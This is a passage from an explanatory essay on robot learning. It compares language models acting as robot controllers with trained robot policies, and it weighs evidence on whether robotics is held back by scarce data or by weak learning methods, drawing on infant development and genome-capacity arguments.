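OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after Anthropic's study. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra received three camera views and chose where to move the grippers. Ordinary planning software calculated the joint movements, and the system used no trained policy. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model tested with the same interface, and DM0.5, the best of 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard.

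| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 1.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 0.9% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead came entirely from generalization and open-ended tasks, which often depend on working out what to do. It arranged blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while the best trained policy did so in 4.7%. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy. In one failure, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. Astra also had a written description of each task and how it was scored, which gave it an advantage over the trained policies.

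A general-purpose model did better on average than 40 policies trained on robot data, which is some evidence against a strong version of the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis. The failure on the tower fits the hypothesis better, but Zhang and colleagues caution that such failures could come from missing physical knowledge, weak perception or the interface.

Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) helps separate these by comparing Astra alone, a trained policy alone, and the two together. In the combined version, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 proposed movements and Astra reviewed them.

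| Simulated test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simple one-arm tasks (success) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks (success) | 26% | about 16% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with fingered hands (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

The benefit of motor training varied greatly by task. Astra hardly needed it to pick up and place objects with a simple gripper. With fingered hands, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task did much better than Astra, which sometimes pushed the object away as it closed the fingers. Using both together worked best for those hands, although Astra supplied only about 12% of the movements, mostly after a missed grasp or a dropped object.

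The first row is weaker evidence against π0.5 than it looks, because that version hadn't trained on any of the test tasks. Astra hadn't either, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

### Real robots and the choice of interface

Tests on real robots show a similar split. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese industry report, describes a test in which Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

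Later versions have improved quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 trials of each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The new version also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

The interface can matter as much as the model. In Toropov (2026), *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, the model Astra succeeded 90% of the time on an object-selection test when it looked at camera images and chose the motions itself. It succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test where it had to pick from a menu of ready-made motions using text descriptions, presumably because the text left out details it needed to see.

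Some setups also give the model robot knowledge. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra beat existing methods by wide margins, but the researchers first gave it successful demonstrations where these existed. Astra turned them into written guidance, reference motions and small helper programs. Those scores therefore measure how well it uses robot data more than how well it does without any. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, one demonstration per task lowered Astra's overall success rate.

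### What 61 successes out of 100 mean

A test published in late November seems to show that language models can now run humanoids. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated G1, the humanoid that no model could get to stand up in Anthropic's study. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

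The models worked as coding agents, which write and run programs to control the robot. This is closer to Anthropic's programmatic control than to choosing every motor command. For each task, the models had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. A ready-made walking controller probably moved the legs, so the models didn't have to work out how to balance 29 joints. In Galbot's tests, GPT-6 Astra generated a humanoid's movements in detail for a separate tracking controller to follow, and it failed all five attempts at an obstacle course, even with the simulation paused while it thought. It is unlikely that two months later, nine models of varying ability could all control a humanoid in that much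 detail without a single failure.

The arm and hand tasks are a better measure of what the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. But the nine models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

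The piano and the abacus have rigid parts in fixed places, so a program can work from measured positions, but it can't do that with a shirt. Five practice episodes and strong general ability were enough for the piano but not for the laundry. Trained robots have struggled with roughly the same kind of task.

### Robots as tools for a language model

Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that a robot could become one more tool for a language model, which can already use a calculator, a search engine or a computer. Researchers used to object that language models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence and understood too little about cause and effect. Isola thinks these limitations are starting to disappear.

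If so, robots could improve very quickly, because one model on a remote server could control many kinds of machine. A manufacturer would only have to give the model access to the robot's sensors and motors. The model could also adapt to some of the differences between robot bodies by reading a description of each one. Isola concedes that dedicated systems still perform far better and that delay and reliability remain problems.

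The delay is still long. In one of Galbot's walking tests, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra. Each call averaged about 40 seconds, for a total wait of nearly three hours. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

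Playground, which sells robot evaluations, expects this to change fast. If the pace since September continued for a year, the success rate would reach about nine in ten, and each completed task would take about three minutes and cost about $12. But three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground's slower two-year trend would put the success rate at only about one in four.

Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student whom Williams interviewed, doubts that models like Astra will take over everything in robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes. But a language model may be useful without controlling a robot in real time, since it can write a fast program to do that or supervise a fast policy.

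### Are these models still untrained for robots?

The case for general ability depends on the models having had no robot training, which is becoming doubtful. Playground compared 21 language models' scores on coding benchmarks with their ratings as robot controllers. The two mostly rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. The general-learning view predicts this correlation, but part of it may arise because the agents control the robots using code.

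The newest leading models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points above the trend and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points above it. On Playground's scale, a lead of $\Delta$ points multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by $10^{\Delta/400}$, so these models' odds were about 9 and 3 times what the trend predicts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, also new, was close to the trend. Playground believes that some AI companies now fine-tune their models for robot use, but says it can't identify the cause from its results.

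Robot training is a plausible explanation for the jump. OpenAI has a robotics team, and 数智前线 reports that the company greatly increased its robotics hiring in September. But better spatial perception could also explain part of the jump. Williams notes that OpenAI advertised Astra's skill at building 3D models of houses, circuit boards and car transmissions. Training on such work might improve a model's judgment of distances without any robot data, and Anthropic's cursor experiment suggests that better distance judgment alone could help a great deal.

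If the companies added large amounts of robot data, the recent gains mainly show that such data is valuable, which supports the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis. If the gains came from geometry and computer use instead, skills from other domains carried over to robots, as Yudkowsky would expect. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune Astra for their tests, but OpenAI's original training may have included robot data.

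Anthropic describes the models in its July study as having no robotics training. It can know this about its own Claude models, but other companies made six of the twelve models. The Claude results are therefore the clearest evidence that robot skill can improve without robot data, but even the best Claude model succeeded only 5.5% of the time at controlling the arm directly. The much larger gains since then come from models whose training outsiders can't check.

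## If people learn physical skills from little data, is data the real shortage?

A person using a robot arm for the first time has no robot data, yet can often do useful work within hours. Too little robot data may therefore not fully explain why a language model handles the arm badly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Patel (2025) concludes that robotics is "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". He argues that if developers had a learner as good as a person, they wouldn't have to visit a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

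This is the strongest challenge to the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, because Patel can accept every experiment in which more data helped and still argue that a better learner wouldn't need so much.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in an interview with Patel a week earlier. He said that AI models generalize far worse than people do, and that a teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice. Ten hours is perhaps 300 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven about a million times that. Much of Waymo's mileage went into carrying passengers and proving that the cars are safer than human drivers, which no new driver has to do. The gap in learning speed is therefore much smaller than a million to one, but probably still very large.

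### Too little data, or a learner that needs too much?

*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per unit of data, and scaling curves can't distinguish low sample efficiency from a shortage of data. In GEN-0's law for the error $L$, $L = (D_c/D)^{\alpha}$, the amount of data $D$ appears only in a ratio with $D_c$, which depends partly on the learning method. A method that cut $D_c$ by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the error as much as collecting 1,000 times as much data.

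To tell whether the shortage is in data or in learning methods, researchers have to keep the data fixed and change the method. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a two-armed robot that learns a new task from one video of a person doing it. The model estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next, and derives the motions from that prediction.

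HOST succeeded 62% of the time on tasks that needed skills absent from its training data. The best earlier method for learning from a single video succeeded 19% of the time, although Chen and colleagues gave it the same video, underlying network and training data. A better method more than tripled the success rate without any new data. HOST also did slightly better than the best conventional policy, which reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task.

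But HOST learned quickly only because it had already learned a lot. Its training set held 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks and 5,847 human videos. A version trained without most of the robot recordings performed poorly, and success rose steadily as Chen and colleagues added them back. They tested only one type of robot, and they note that video doesn't show how hard the person is pressing.

*DexRoam* (2026) also found that a robot needs some experience of its own. With 50 human demonstrations per task and no robot demonstrations, its policies never succeeded. Adding ten robot demonstrations raised performance sharply, and adding 25 matched or beat a policy trained on 50 robot demonstrations alone.

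### Moravec's billion years of experience

People don't start from nothing either. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes a 1988 passage in which Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He thought conscious reasoning was a thin layer on top of this, and that abstract thought seems difficult only because it is so new that people haven't mastered it yet.

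If Moravec is right, the teenager needs only ten hours behind the wheel because evolution has already supplied most of the knowledge that physical skills require. His explanation therefore supports the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, but the knowledge is in a form that nobody can record or download.

Sutskever suggested checking how much evolution contributes by comparing old skills with recent ones. He thinks there is a strong case that evolution helped people a lot with vision and locomotion, since their ancestors depended on both. He remembers that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, even though he had spent most of his time at home. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

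The check works only if new skills don't draw on old ones. Narayanan suspects that reasoning builds on older animal abilities. If so, a student's quick progress in algebra may also depend on evolutionary inheritance, so it can't show that people's learning method is better.

Narayanan has other doubts about Moravec's explanation. One of Moravec's examples of easy machine reasoning was STRIPS, a 1970s program that could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in narrow settings with complete rules. Reasoning in open-ended settings needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the evolutionarily old skills that are hard for machines. Language models now reason well about many open-ended subjects, but they first absorbed common sense from huge amounts of text, so their success doesn't show that reasoning is a separate, easy skill. Narayanan also complains that AI researchers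 tend to invent explanations about the brain without training in neuroscience or evolutionary biology.

### How much can a genome hold?

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) accepts part of the evolutionary explanation but disputes what evolution could have passed on. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and if each stores about a byte, it holds 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, it would be 750 megabytes, which doesn't affect the argument.) Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, since people share a significant part of it with plants.

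Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, had made a similar calculation. Picking out one of 100 billion neurons takes

$$\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37 \text{ bits}$$

so a list of where 100 trillion connections lead would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 6 × 10⁹, which is roughly 600,000 times too few.

The genome therefore can't specify the brain's learned connection strengths one by one. Erdil concludes that evolution could have encoded only the brain's general architecture, learning algorithm and some basic instincts. In his view, evolution is like designing a neural network and choosing how to train it, and the training itself happens during a person's life.

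Erdil then argues that the brain must have better algorithms than current AI. He estimates that it performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ in total by age 30. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation and far more data, so if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would already be superhuman. He expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that evolved long ago and are important for survival, such as seeing and moving. A skill's age alone isn't enough, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

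This is a good argument about language models but a weaker one about robots. π0.5's training compute, about 6 × 10²² operations, is below even Erdil's lowest estimate for the brain, and its network is thousands of times smaller than the brain's. Some of the brain's apparent advantage in algorithms could therefore come from its much larger network. Sutskever also suggested that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the brain's advantage in computation even larger.

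### What newborn animals can already do

A small genome can still hold a lot of useful knowledge. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents, so it can't have learned this by watching them.

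Zador thinks the genome stores rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" can lay out a grid of any size. More complicated rules could produce circuits that work at birth or that make particular things easy to learn. Rats, for example, seem to be born with a tendency to form mental maps, but each rat has to learn its own surroundings.

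Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea with artificial networks. They used a small network as the "genome". It received labels for two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers wanted to minimize

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

where $G$ is the genome, $E_0(G)$ is the error the larger network makes before it has learned anything, and $H(G)$ is the size of the genome. The constant $\gamma$ sets how heavily size counts. In practice, they chose a size and then looked for the genome with the lowest error.

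In a test on handwritten digits, a genome with about 2,000 parameters produced a network with about 600,000. Before any training of its own, that network recognized 94% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome less than a thousandth of the network's size, the network still recognized 79% correctly before training.

In a harder test on color photographs, the compressed networks also started well ahead but then learned no faster than ordinary ones. The genome had passed on a skill but not a better ability to learn, whereas Erdil's argument emphasizes the learning algorithm. The skill could also be too specific, as a network that started out able to read digits learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than one with random initial weights.

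These were image networks, and most of the compression ratios were in the hundreds, while describing the brain's connections would take more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome holds. But robot policies are much smaller than brains. At one byte per parameter, the policy that Digit used to walk outdoors would take up 1.4 megabytes, or about 0.2% of a 750-megabyte genome. π0.7, which handles objects, would take up 5 gigabytes, nearly seven times the size of the genome. The genome could easily hold something like a walking policy even without compression. A policy for general handling would need much more compression, and people may have to learn more of that skill for themselves.

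### How much data does a child get?

Zador notes that people spend more of their lives learning than perhaps any other animal. A baby takes about a year to walk, which a colt can do within hours of birth, and the baby gets a lot of data during that year.

Franchak, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Infants' Daily Routines Shape Opportunities for Perceptual-Motor Exploration*, report that newborns sleep 16 to 18 hours a day, falling to 12.9 hours at six months and 12.6 at a year. A baby is therefore awake for about 3,700 hours in its first year. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for around 16,000 hours by the age of four. He also estimates that the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*). By these estimates, a four-year-old has taken in nearly 10¹⁴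 bytes through the eyes, about as much as a large language model gets from text.

Time spent handling objects is a better comparison for robots. Franchak and colleagues texted parents at random moments and asked what their babies were doing. At 10 to 13 months, the babies were holding something in 44.5% of reports of play and 51.1% of reports of eating or drinking. That suggests they hold objects for about 40% of their waking time. If that share stays similar, a four-year-old has had roughly 6,000 hours of practice handling objects.

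| Learner | Hours |
|---|---|
| One-year-old, awake | about 3,700 |
| Four-year-old, awake | about 16,000 |
| Four-year-old, holding something | about 6,000 |
| Sixteen-year-old, awake | about 77,000 |
| π0.5, real robot data | over 10,000 |
| GEN-0, recordings of people | 270,000 |
| DYNA-2, video of people | over 1,000,000 |

A four-year-old has had a lot of hands-on experience, but by this count some robot models, including π0.5, have now had more. π0.5 may well fold a shirt more neatly than most four-year-olds, but a child copes much better with unfamiliar objects and places, where robots lag most. A shortage of hours can't explain this gap. The variety of the child's data can't easily explain it either, since small children see so little beyond their own homes, so the comparison doesn't resolve Patel's challenge.

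But an hour of experience may teach a child more than an hour of data teaches a robot, because children feel what they touch and choose what to do next. Healio's *Active exuberant play helps infants develop cognitive social skills* (2021) describes babies moving among dozens of objects an hour, with half of the contacts lasting less than ten seconds. The babies spent as much time on boxes, stools and cabinet doors as on toys.

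Toddlers also fail often as they learn. *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, by the psychologist Karen Adolph and colleagues, found that they average 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* puts the daily total at about 9,000 steps, which would mean about 65 falls at that rate. In *Learning while developing*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Adolph argues that this varied, error-filled practice is well suited to building adaptable behavior. Robot policies are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, which rarely show what happens after a mistake.

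A reader commenting on Erdil's essay suggests that people underrate this practice because they don't remember it. Walking feels easy to adults, who have forgotten the years they spent learning it.

### Three things people mean by knowledge

The argument about people uses the word "knowledge" in three senses.

| Sense | In people | Nearest equivalent for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Books, lessons and other people's demonstrations | Text, human video and robot episodes |
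| Evolved priors | Brain wiring, instincts and ways of learning | The network's design and learning algorithm |
| Practice | Years of moving, touching and failing | Trial and error, simulated or real |

Robots' lag is most directly evidence about the effect of scarce recorded data, because robotics has far less of it than language does. It is also evidence about the effect of limited practice, since robots caught up in walking once simulation gave them nearly unlimited attempts.

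We can learn much less from the lag about evolved priors. Neither robots nor language models inherit any, but the lack might hurt robots more, because text already contains the results of human thinking. Nobody can test this by giving a robot a billion years of evolution. Developers can only substitute something else, most obviously pretraining. Zador points out that training a network from scratch has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, so it unsurprisingly takes more data than childhood learning alone.

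Evolved priors also make it harder to separate Hanson's content from Yudkowsky's architecture. A brain that expects solid objects to stay solid has an architecture suited to learning about cups, but it also contains a fact about the world, which evolution took a very long time to find. Engineers might find equally useful designs much faster. HOST's improvement from 19% to 62% on the same data is a small example, and it suggests that the amount of data robots need could fall.

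## How much should progress since 2024 change the verdict?

Robots now need far less data for a new task than they did in 2024. Physical Intelligence released π0, its first generalist policy (one trained on many tasks and robots), in October 2024. Developers usually had to record demonstrations of each task and fine-tune on them to get the best results from such policies. In August 2026, Generalist's GEN-1.5 attempted short tasks after a single demonstration lasting a few seconds.

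The table lists the main releases, with the developers' own figures. A dash means there is no single success rate for the task.

| Date | Model | Task | Success | New data for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | Handling tasks such as folding boxes | — | Demonstrations |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | Cleaning unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms | — | None from the new rooms |
| November 2025 | π\*0.6 | Making espresso, folding laundry, assembling boxes | Failures roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks | Demonstrations, plus practice on the robot |
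| April 2026 | GEN-1 | Three repetitive tasks, such as packing phones | 99% | About an hour of robot data per task |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer | Partial alone, much better with coaching | No demonstrations, only spoken coaching |
| August 2026 | GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, such as opening a jar | 59%, or 83% with more data | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds, or 5 minutes of data |
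| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting car parts on a production line | 96% | A few weeks of further training |

The tasks differ too much for the success rates to form a trend. The last column is more informative, but its values don't fall steadily. The two models that succeeded more than 95% of the time needed an hour of data or weeks of training, and the model that needed only seconds of data failed about 40% of the time.

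### From 64% to 99% with an hour of data

GEN-1 made the largest jump in reliability. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data, so for each task it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot from about an hour of robot data.

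Generalist also showed long runs without human help, including more than 200 boxes folded in a row. A policy with a 99% success rate would fold 200 boxes without a failure only about 13% of the time. Either GEN-1's true success rate on boxes is above 99% or Generalist chose a good run.

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that knowledge is the bottleneck, because the two policies differed mainly in whether they had pretraining. Physical Intelligence found the same thing in its Robot Olympics tests.

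The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data and computation than GEN-0, but Generalist had also improved the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model produces its actions. The pretraining set had slightly less than doubled in size. With the illustrative exponent used earlier for GEN-0's scaling law, a full doubling would cut prediction error by about 7%, yet failures fell from 36% to 1%. This suggests that much of the rise came from better methods, though it doesn't prove that the extra data was unimportant, because a small improvement in prediction can sometimes produce a large improvement in success.

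The robot's speed suggests the same. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds to fold an identical one. GEN-1 can also work faster than the demonstrations it learned from, which is hard to achieve by imitation alone. Generalist attributes the speed partly to learning from experience and partly to pretraining on data from people moving at normal speed.

Three tasks are a small sample, and all three are repetitive. Generalist says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need an even higher rate.

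### The sweet potato and the air fryer

Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 a less familiar job, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They had collected no demonstrations of a robot loading food into one. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the task but didn't finish.

They then talked the robot through the task one step at a time, as one might with a person who had never used the appliance, and it did much better. After several coaching sessions, they used the spoken instructions to fine-tune a second policy that generates the steps itself. The robot could then do the task without a coach, even though nobody had ever steered its arms through it.

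The coaching helped because π0.7 could already carry out most of the individual steps but lacked a reliable plan for putting them together. Such a plan is also a kind of knowledge, but it is much easier to supply than motor skill, since instructions for air fryers are easy to find online and a person can say them aloud.

The researchers also tried to find out where π0.7 had learned about air fryers. After a long search, they found two of the company's own episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, and some data from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm. They think π0.7 combined what it learned from such episodes with what its vision-language model had learned from the web.

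### A new task after one demonstration

GEN-1.5 can start a new task without further training. The model has a 30-second memory, which normally holds what the robot has just sensed and done. Generalist puts a recording of the new task into this memory, usually one a person made with a pair of handheld grippers. The model then controls the robot as if it were continuing from that recording.

On ten tasks, including handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist then trained the model on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Ten training steps, each a single adjustment of the model's parameters, raised the average success rate to 83%. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps.

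The robot could also combine demonstrations. Generalist gave it one recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out. The robot did both in sequence and worked out the movements in between, which neither recording contained.

极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Ted Xiao, a researcher who had worked on Google's robot models, called this the best result so far toward a goal the field has pursued for years. Generalist, however, describes the tasks as simple and short. Household chores consist of many such tasks. If a chore has five steps and the robot can't recover from a failed one, a 59% success rate per step means it finishes the chore about 7% of the time. With 83% per step it finishes about 39% of the time, and with 99% about 95%.

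The test also lacks an important control. Generalist doesn't report how often the robot succeeds with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of the wrong task. A robot facing a closed jar might sometimes open it anyway. Generalist did notice this kind of behavior in models that were trained only to put one block in a bowl but sometimes sorted several blocks by color. Without the control, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 59% comes from the demonstration.

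### Reliable work still takes more than one demonstration

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model (VLA) as its most capable. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette, and its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task. If these are relative increases, the baseline failed at least half the time on the tasks where success doubled.

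The 96% figure comes from a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One Gemini model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind didn't disclose how long the robot took or how many attempts it made, so 96% could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000.

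宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes the humanoid, as saying that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved performance, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. That is fast for an industrial robot that has to cope with loose parts, but it still took weeks to train the robot for one job.

Physical Intelligence's customers also still collect data for each task. The company announced in October that other companies could fine-tune its latest models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). These customers record demonstrations, train the model, test it on their robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one company's robot could smooth the edges of small metal parts.

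Progress is also uneven across tasks. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the previous Gemini robot model tied a trash bag 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, said robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

### Are the robots just remixing their training data?

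The most common objection to results like the air fryer test is that the task may not have been very new. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examined the DROID recording in Physical Intelligence's video, in which the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is very close to opening the drawer and putting in a sweet potato. Researchers have had the same argument about language models for years, because test questions, or very similar ones, sometimes turn up in the training text.

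Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large and varied to say exactly how new a test is. But they think compositional generalization means recombining familiar pieces. According to The Decoder, they add that it makes no practical difference whether a robot has generalized a skill or remixed what it learned in similar situations.

That reply would satisfy someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but it is less useful for finding out what limits robots. If robots can do only tasks whose pieces are already in their data, then they are still limited by how much data they have learned from, even though each new task takes little extra effort. If they can work out skills that are missing from the data, general learning ability matters more.

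π0.7 does more than replay whole episodes. Its training data contained robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and the researchers had not collected any data of the reverse. When they asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to ignore the instruction and do the familiar task. The researchers also kept recordings from earlier rounds of such tests out of the training data, so π0.7 could not have practiced on them. Still, opening the doors and carrying the food were all familiar actions. The result shows useful remixing, but not the invention of a new skill.

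GEN-1.5's use of a dustpan is a stronger candidate. Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, then replaced the brush with other objects. The robot used a banana as a brush, but with a dustpan it lifted the block on the pan and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing that looked much like this.

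However, that search compared written descriptions of the scenes, so it could miss an action that nobody had described. The pretraining data includes activities recorded in homes, where people often empty dustpans. Developers and outsiders can also disagree about how similar two scenes are even when both have seen them, as they did with the bottle in the air fryer.

Generalist's own explanation of its model's fast learning is closer to remixing, since it describes the demonstration as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten training steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that most of the skill was already there. Generalist also didn't check beforehand whether the ten test tasks were in the pretraining data. The tasks were new in the sense that nobody had prepared the model for them, but the pretraining data may have included many examples of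 people opening jars.

### Everything grew at once

The trend since 2024 can't show what caused robots' new skills, because several possible causes changed at once. Robot datasets grew enormously, investment in humanoid companies more than doubled in a year, and developers trained larger models with better methods. 极客公园 reports that Generalist expanded GEN-0 to more than 10 billion parameters after its first experiments. The company hasn't published GEN-1.5's size or full training recipe, so outsiders can't list everything that changed.

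A small formula shows the difficulty. Suppose performance $P$ depends on the amount of data $d$ and the quality of the methods $m$:

$$P = a + b\,d + c\,m$$

If methods improve in step with data, so that $m = kd$, this becomes

$$P = a + (b + ck)\,d$$

Plotting performance against data can measure only the sum $b + ck$. The line would look the same whether data caused all the improvement ($c = 0$) or methods did ($b = 0$). Adding money, model size and hardware as possible causes makes the effects even harder to separate.

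Robot hands are one of the few things that didn't change much. All of π0.7's robots used grippers with two parallel jaws, like those in the Robot Olympics, so better hands can't explain most of what Physical Intelligence's robots learned to do. DeepMind's trial, however, used a newer humanoid.

Ai and colleagues came close to changing the method while keeping the data fixed when they trained versions of π0.7 with and without performance labels. The training data included slow, clumsy and failed episodes, each labelled with how fast and how well the robot had performed. At run time, they prompted the model for fast, high-quality work. The version trained without the labels did worse on every task in the comparison.

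The Decoder describes a further test in which the researchers added more data of lower quality. The extra data made the model worse without the labels, but the model kept improving when they were included. So it makes little sense to divide the progress between data and methods, because the same data could help or hurt depending on the method.

### Learning from the robot's own practice

Reinforcement learning from a robot's own attempts is the most important new method in this period. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence used it. The policy first learns a task from demonstrations, then practices it for one or more rounds.

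1. The robot attempts the task. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, called a *value function*, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. The policy trains on both good and bad attempts. Each action comes with a label that says whether it left the robot better off than expected.
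4. The robot practices again with the updated policy, which now aims for the better kind of action.

The label in step 3 depends on a quantity called the *advantage*. If the value function predicts $T_{\text{before}}$ remaining steps, and $T_{\text{after}}$ after the robot has taken $N$ more, then

$$\text{advantage} = T_{\text{before}} - (N + T_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose the robot is folding a box and the value function predicts 200 more steps. Fifty steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is 200 − (50 + 120) = 30, so those actions saved about 30 steps. If the robot had dropped the box and the prediction had risen to 220, the advantage would have been −70.

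This practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

The improvement came from a better method, but practice also gave the policy new data, so this result can't fully separate the effects of method and data. Physical Intelligence later used recordings from π\*0.6's practice in 2025 to train π0.7, released in 2026. That single model matched the specialized versions of π\*0.6 on their own tasks, without further training for each task. It did clearly worse when Ai and colleagues trained it without any recordings of robots working on their own.

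Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison of methods in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They started with π0.5, which picked up household objects in a simulator about 30% of the time. They then let it practice on 1 to 144 tasks, with 200 attempts at each, and compared three ways of learning from the attempts.

- In the simplest, the policy imitated its own successes.
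- In the second, the policy didn't change. A value function scored 32 possible movements and the robot carried out the best one.
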